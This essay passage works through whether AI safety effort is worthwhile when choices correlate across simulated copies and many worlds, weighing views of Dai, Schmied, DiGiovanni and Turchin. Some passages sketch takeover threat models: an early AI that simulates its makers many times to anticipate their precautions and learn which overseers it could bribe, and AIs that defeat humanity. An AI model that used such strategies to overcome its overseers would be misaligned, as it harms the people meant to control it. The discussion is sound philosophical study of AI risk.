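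These small differences matter especially for the argument from correlated choices. If the copies are exact, their choices match perfectly, and one could argue that their losses count only once. But choices can match even when lives differ. A thousand women may all take up safety work for the same reasons, while the people they would otherwise have helped have different names and illnesses. Their choices are then nearly as correlated as those of exact copies, and there is no good reason to ignore any of the losses.

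### Whether simulated lives count for less

Another reason to give simulated people less weight is that they may not be conscious. Suppose you think there is a 10 percent chance that they are. Your effort loses 1,000 units if they are conscious, but only the one unit in the original world if they are not. The expected loss is about 101 units, so an effort that gains 500 is worth making. It is also worth making for a causal reasoner, because if simulated people are not conscious, she must be an original.

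Tomasik is quite confident that he would care about simulated humans. He points out that people who wouldn't are also less likely to care about the far future, since most minds are digital in many of the scenarios with the largest populations. In the example, much of the 500 units might be good lives of digital people. It would be inconsistent to count those lives in full but dismiss people in simulations merely because they run on computers.

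The calculation becomes stranger if you are unsure how much simulated lives matter morally. Suppose the 500 units go to biological people, and you think a simulated person's good is equally likely to matter as much as a biological person's or a hundredth as much. If you measure everything in units of biological good, a unit of simulated good is worth 0.505 on average. The effort then narrowly fails, because it sacrifices about 505 units to gain 500.

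But you could just as well measure everything in units of simulated good. A unit of biological good is then worth either one or 100 of them, or 50.5 on average. The effort gains 500 × 50.5, or 25,250 units, and loses only about 1,050. It is now easily worthwhile, although your moral uncertainty hasn't changed. Philosophers call this the two-envelopes problem. Tomasik mentions it as a difficulty for anyone with this kind of uncertainty but does not try to solve it. He suggests that the part of you that cares about simulated people should still have some influence on what you do.

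Some people have proposed giving a being less moral weight the more information it takes to specify where that being is. You could locate a woman on the original Earth by her planet and her place in the order of human births. To locate her simulated copy, you would also have to specify the computer and the simulation. The copy would count for less, and so would the simulated people around her. Tomasik replies that the same rule gives a low weight to most of the beings in a vast future, who are just as hard to locate. Nobody has worked out whether the rule would favour safety effort overall.

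### Dai's change of mind

In 2010, Dai accepted that the unsimulated copy's choices might matter most. By 2025, Dai thought, for four reasons, that influence through simulated copies was about equally important.

The first is that there are probably universes with vastly more computing power than ours, so more simulations are likely to contain Wei Dai. Dai had already argued in *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, a 2018 LessWrong post, that such simulations seem likely if every mathematically possible universe exists, as physicist Max Tegmark has proposed. When another user asked in 2025 what supported the claim about universes with more computing power, Dai agreed that the question was very hard to reason about and called the claim a best guess.

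The second reason is that simulators could have many motives besides interest in their ancestors. Dai mentions curiosity about aliens, entertainment, altruism, a wish to collect philosophical ideas, and trade between civilizations that can only predict each other. The third reason is that Dai has been fortunate in ways that seem more likely in a simulation. This seems like weak evidence, because a world of eight billion people contains many very lucky ones whether or not anybody is simulating it.

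The fourth reason is that, in Dai's view, humanity has become more likely to go through the transition to advanced AI blindly, with its main decision makers ignoring important philosophical and strategic ideas. That makes trying to influence the unsimulated world less valuable if the people in charge are so inattentive that further effort will hardly change what they do. Poor prospects alone don't make effort less valuable, because raising the chance of a good future from 10 to 20 percent adds as much as raising it from 60 to 70 percent.

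Dai's revision is a judgement about the overall importance of two kinds of influence, not a rule that one simulated life counts as much as one original life, so it does not tell us what value of *v* to use in the example. It also involves a benefit that Tomasik's comparison leaves out. Dai now thinks and writes with possible simulators as an additional audience, hoping that some will find the ideas useful even if people in this world largely ignore them.

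## Whether correlated safety effort does good

The calculations so far give safety effort a positive value wherever it makes a difference. But people who try to make AI safer can end up making it more dangerous, and an original who chooses as you do will make the same mistake. The 5,000 units in the test case could then be a loss.

*A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Schmied, 2026) describes several possible harms of safety work. Bad regulation could increase the risk of war between great powers or help an authoritarian government. Safety research could speed up AI development or make a careless company look careful. Attempts to control AI systems could turn them against us. Schmied is still about 60 percent confident that AI safety work has done more good than harm so far, though this estimate could easily change.

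Suppose we apply that 60 percent figure to a single effort that gains 5,000 units if it helps and loses 5,000 if it backfires. Its expected value is 0.6 × 5,000 − 0.4 × 5,000, or 1,000 units. Having more copies doesn't make the gamble safer. If a thousand originals in a large universe make your choice in similar circumstances, they will tend to succeed or fail together, so you have a 60 percent chance of gaining five million units and a 40 percent chance of losing five million.

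### Schmied's default

Schmied left out the possibility that most of our impact comes through correlated choices or through effects on the world outside a simulation. Schmied explains in a footnote that we know only our own reality, so whatever is good here should "naively" have good correlated effects too. Schmied accepts that correlation may favour somewhat more cooperation than we would otherwise choose.

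Anthony DiGiovanni, who has written a series of posts on how little we can foresee the effects of our actions, objected the same day, 19 June 2026, that Schmied was judging unfamiliar effects by familiar ones. Schmied replied first that the only thing correlation can directly do is make other agents act as we do, so if our action is good, theirs should be too. He also argued that whatever our simulators want from us, a good outcome in the simulation is probably good for their world. Schmied accepted that this second claim was a vague extrapolation but stood by the first.

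The argument from correlated choices depends only on the first claim. DiGiovanni doubted that claim because we understand so little about what makes two agents similar. For example, you might cooperate because doing so is evidence that distant agents will promote your values, but their attempts might backfire. Schmied asked why their attempts should backfire if ours don't. DiGiovanni replied by asking why anyone should expect those attempts to succeed.

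Schmied has the better case when both the person and her world are faithful copies, because the same act can help in one world and do harm in another only if the worlds differ, as they would if simulators varied the conditions. Suppose a woman and her simulated copy both publish a method for making AI systems follow instructions, and do so for the same reasons. In the simulation, a careful company leads the field and uses the method to prevent an accident. In the original world, a reckless company leads, and the method does no good because it lets the company sell a system it would otherwise have had to hold back.

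The default also works better if the people whose choices match ours want what we want. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, criticizes the idea that you should seek a compromise with the values of everyone who decides much as you do. The post sketches a model in which agents are much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. If so, this helps Schmied's case, because the people who act as we do will mostly be working for things we care about.

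### Effects we have not thought of

DiGiovanni's broader objection is that the effects we can think of are a "super tiny sliver" of those a fully aware person would weigh, and a biased sample. For instance, we may be more likely to think of possibilities that interest us. In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) distinguishes this from ordinary uncertainty about which of several futures will happen, because an unaware person has never conceived of many of the possible futures.

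*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives the argument in three premises. First, to prefer one act to another for the good of everyone, we need a reason to think that an idealized version of ourselves, able to weigh every possible consequence, would give the preferred act the higher expected value. Second, we have no such reason if our understanding of the consequences is too coarse. Third, our understanding is that coarse for any two acts we might compare. It concludes that we have no impartial reason to prefer safety work to anything else.

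Suppose the effects you can foresee are worth 1,000 units. You think the expected value of all the others lies somewhere between −10,000 and 10,000, but you have no grounds for choosing a figure. The total then lies between −9,000 and 11,000, so you cannot say whether the effort is better or worse than doing nothing. DiGiovanni argues that you cannot settle on 1,000 by assuming the unknown effects cancel out, because not knowing whether they are good or bad overall is different from knowing that they balance exactly. Discovering just one new consideration would upset an exact balance.

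If the range were only −500 to 500, the total would lie between 500 and 1,500, so the effort would be worthwhile on any estimate. DiGiovanni's conclusion therefore requires both that the effects we have missed could outweigh those we can see and that a rational person should not simply go with her best guess. Schmied's default can still hold if either condition fails. Schmied thinks the first fails, at least for simulators, because we can make reasonable guesses about their intentions.

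This objection applies equally to safety work in an unsimulated world. It gives nobody a reason to stop, because stopping has unknown effects too, and it leaves other reasons to act, such as honesty and compassion. DiGiovanni adds that a person who ignores the effects she cannot weigh should arguably favour near-term causes, which for the programmer would again mean choosing the food bank. Tomasik's thousandfold discount for far-future acts allowed partly for the same ignorance, but on DiGiovanni's view any particular figure would be arbitrary.

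### What the simulators do with what they learn

Schmied can easily think of motives that would make our success neutral or good for the simulators' world, but finds it hard to think of one that would make it bad. DiGiovanni doubts that we can understand the motives of "alien intelligences" at all. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (Turchin, Batin and colleagues, 2019) lists many possible motives, which provide a test of Schmied's claim.

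Some simulators would, like us, want AI to be safe. An AI that wanted its next version to be safe might simulate the arrival of AI many times to find out which designs lead to disaster. It could learn as much from our failure as from our success. It needs an accurate answer, so our success would not harm its world but might do it little extra good.

Other simulators would be indifferent to us. Turchin and colleagues think indifference is more likely than kindness, because most benevolent AIs would refuse to recreate a history in which children die of cancer. They allow that a benevolent AI might do so if it switched off people's experiences during intense pain. If an indifferent simulator is running our world for entertainment, our safety research probably makes no difference to the simulator's world. Any value the research has outside the simulation would then come from its correlation with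 the original's choice.

A hostile simulator is the hardest case for Schmied's argument. Turchin and colleagues suggest that an early AI, still under its makers' control, might simulate them anywhere from ten to thousands of times in order to overcome them. Every precaution the simulated people took would show the AI what to expect from the real ones. Because the real world's future would still be undecided, the simulated people could do real harm.

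Suppose a precaution is worth 5,000 units to the original world if it surprises the AI, but only 2,000 if the AI has already seen it in a simulation. If you are an exact simulated copy of someone in the original world and you count correlation, you should still take the precaution, because the original world gains 2,000 units if you both take it and nothing if neither of you does. A causal theorist who knew she was simulated and cared about the original world would disagree. If her original was going to take the precaution anyway, taking it herself would only warn the AI and reduce its value by 3,000 units. Even if you count correlation, the precaution would do net harm if it taught the AI something more damaging, such as which of its overseers it could bribe.

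Hostile simulators might also use what they learned against other civilizations, as the AI that Miller and Turchin imagine could do to its rivals. Some motives would therefore make our success harmful, so Schmied's claim is too strong. Safety effort could still do more good than harm. Suppose that your effort is worth 2,500 units through its correlation with the original, and that its influence on the simulators adds 500 if they are friendly, adds nothing if they are indifferent and subtracts 4,000 if they are hostile. With chances of 30, 50 and 20 percent, the expected value of that influence is −650 units, which leaves a total of 1,850. If the chance of friendly simulators stayed at 30 percent, the chance of hostile ones would have to exceed about 66 percent before the effort did more harm than good.

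Nobody has good grounds for these percentages. Turchin and colleagues concede that we may be unable to work out what kind of AI would be simulating us. They also discuss the objection that people in a simulation can infer nothing about its creators, which they don't think refutes the simulation argument, though they accept that it casts doubt on our guesses about the creators' ethics. The argument from correlated choices is stronger when it relies on the original's choice rather than on what the simulators want, because the link between you and the original doesn't depend on how anyone responds to your work.

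### When a simulation ends

Safety effort could also affect how long a simulation lasts. Turchin and colleagues expect simulators to end a simulation once it has served its purpose. A simulation meant to study the arrival of advanced AI should therefore end soon after the AI arrives, once the simulators have the most interesting data and before the simulation needs too much computing power. Turchin and colleagues expect this within tens to hundreds of years, whatever the result.

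If the simulation will end either way, our effort can at most change the date. But even a small effect on the date could matter when there are many copies. Suppose the people in a simulation lose 10,000 units if it ends early, and your effort raises the chance of an early end by one in a thousand. The expected loss is ten units in each simulation, but across 999 simulations it is 9,990, nearly twice the 5,000 units gained in the original world. Your effort could equally benefit the people in a simulation. Turchin and colleagues speculate that a benevolent AI created inside a simulation might merge with its simulators, and that the simulators would switch off or punish a malevolent one.

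Greene gives two other reasons why simulators might end a simulation. First, its inhabitants might begin running simulations of their own, which might contain further simulations, and so on. Such a program might never finish, and programmers today usually terminate programs like that. Second, the inhabitants might discover that they are simulated. If experimental proof changed how they behaved, researchers could no longer learn much from their history about an unsimulated one. Greene compares looking for such proof to playing Russian roulette to find out whether a gun is loaded.

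Discussing the argument from correlated choices should be much safer, because unsimulated people would have the same discussion. Turchin and colleagues add that people had debated the simulation hypothesis for about 20 years without anyone ending the simulation. This is weak evidence that such discussion is safe, because if someone had ended the simulation, we would not be here to observe it.

The danger from nested simulations makes correlation directly relevant to the choice of whether to run them. In Greene's example, a computer scientist named Margaret gains one unit by running her simulations if she is unsimulated, but loses one if she is simulated, because her simulators will terminate her. She gains and loses nothing by not running them. If her simulated counterparts choose as she does, running the simulations is evidence that she is simulated, so under evidential decision theory she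 should not run them. Causal decision theory may give her no stable advice, because running them looks more dangerous as she becomes more certain that she will, and safer as she becomes more certain that she won't.

Turchin and colleagues think humanity will face Margaret's choice when it is about to build an AI that can run such simulations. Her reasoning applies less well if aliens are simulating us, since their decision may not resemble ours. Functional decision theory might still link the two decisions if the aliens reason as we do, but in an infinite universe some civilizations would take the risk anyway.

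### Worlds whose outcome is already settled

Safety effort may also do neither good nor harm. Making AI safe could be so hard that almost every civilization fails, or so easy that almost every one succeeds. One person's work would then change nothing in most worlds. It might seem to matter only through its correlation with the work of people in worlds where either outcome is still possible.

A critic raised this point with an AI safety researcher in a 2024 exchange on LessWrong. They were discussing whether surviving humans might pay AIs elsewhere to spare the people those AIs had defeated. The survivors would live in other branches of the quantum multiverse, which on one interpretation of physics contains a branch for each way chance events can turn out. The critic argued that our decision to pay if we survive is correlated with that of luckier versions of ourselves, so by making it we would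 partly be saving ourselves.

The researcher disagreed, arguing that if a population fails, the share of branches in which those same people survive is probably far below 2^-75, or about one in 4 × 10^22. Any rescuers would have to come from branches that split from ours much earlier. They would be more like strangers, and we could not fairly take credit for the rescue.

The critic then asked why anyone who thought the outcome was so settled would work on AI safety instead of buying malaria nets. If the answer was that their work is correlated with the work of people in worlds where safety work could change the outcome, the critic asked why correlation should not count for the payments too.

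The researcher's answer did not depend on correlation. Physics may have settled the outcome, but we don't know which way, because we don't know how people will respond to arguments or how sensibly governments will act. The critic replied that quantum chance also affects which children are born. If one researcher's career can make a real difference to the outcome, so can the chance events that led to that researcher's birth, and the outcome cannot be so insensitive to chance. The researcher agreed that chance could change a great deal over decades, but had meant the tiny figure for people already close to disaster. On this view, safety work is worth doing because our own world might still be saved.

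This is a good reason to work on safety as long as you don't know which kind of world you are in. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that your world is on the edge, where your effort would be worth 5,000 units, and that making the effort means giving up 100 units in any world. Its expected value is 0.05 × 5,000 − 100, or 150 units, so it is worth making. Adding up the results for a thousand such worlds leads to the same conclusion, since the 250,000 units gained in the 50 worlds on the edge exceed the 100,000 given up across all of them. If the chance were only 1 percent, the effort would not be worth making by either method. Correlation makes a difference only if you learn that your own world is settled or that you are simulated.

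A person who knows she is simulated can't hope to save her own world, so she has to rely on the correlation between her choices and the original's. But the outcome in the original's world may also be settled, whatever the original does. If an even chance of being a faithful copy makes her effort worth 2,500 units, a 5 percent chance that effort could change the outcome in the original's world reduces this to 125. That 5 percent may be too low if simulators prefer to study histories that could go either way.

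Anyone who relies on correlation still has to answer the critic's question about consistency. They can reasonably give correlation more weight for safety work than for payments if the two cases differ. People in worlds on the edge face the same choice about safety work as we do, with much the same evidence. Survivors deciding whether to pay would know that they had won, and would have to give up real wealth for people they could hardly tell apart from civilizations that never existed. Payments might also achieve little even if the correlation were perfect. The researcher chose 2^-75 because, at roughly that share of surviving branches, the survivors could afford to buy a single star.

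It would be inconsistent to say that people like us exist in many worlds whose survival is uncertain but in almost no worlds that survive, because some of the uncertain worlds will survive. A person also has to be consistent about her other choices. An engineer who believes that her safety research counts in a thousand worlds has to say the same about the years she spent making AI more powerful.
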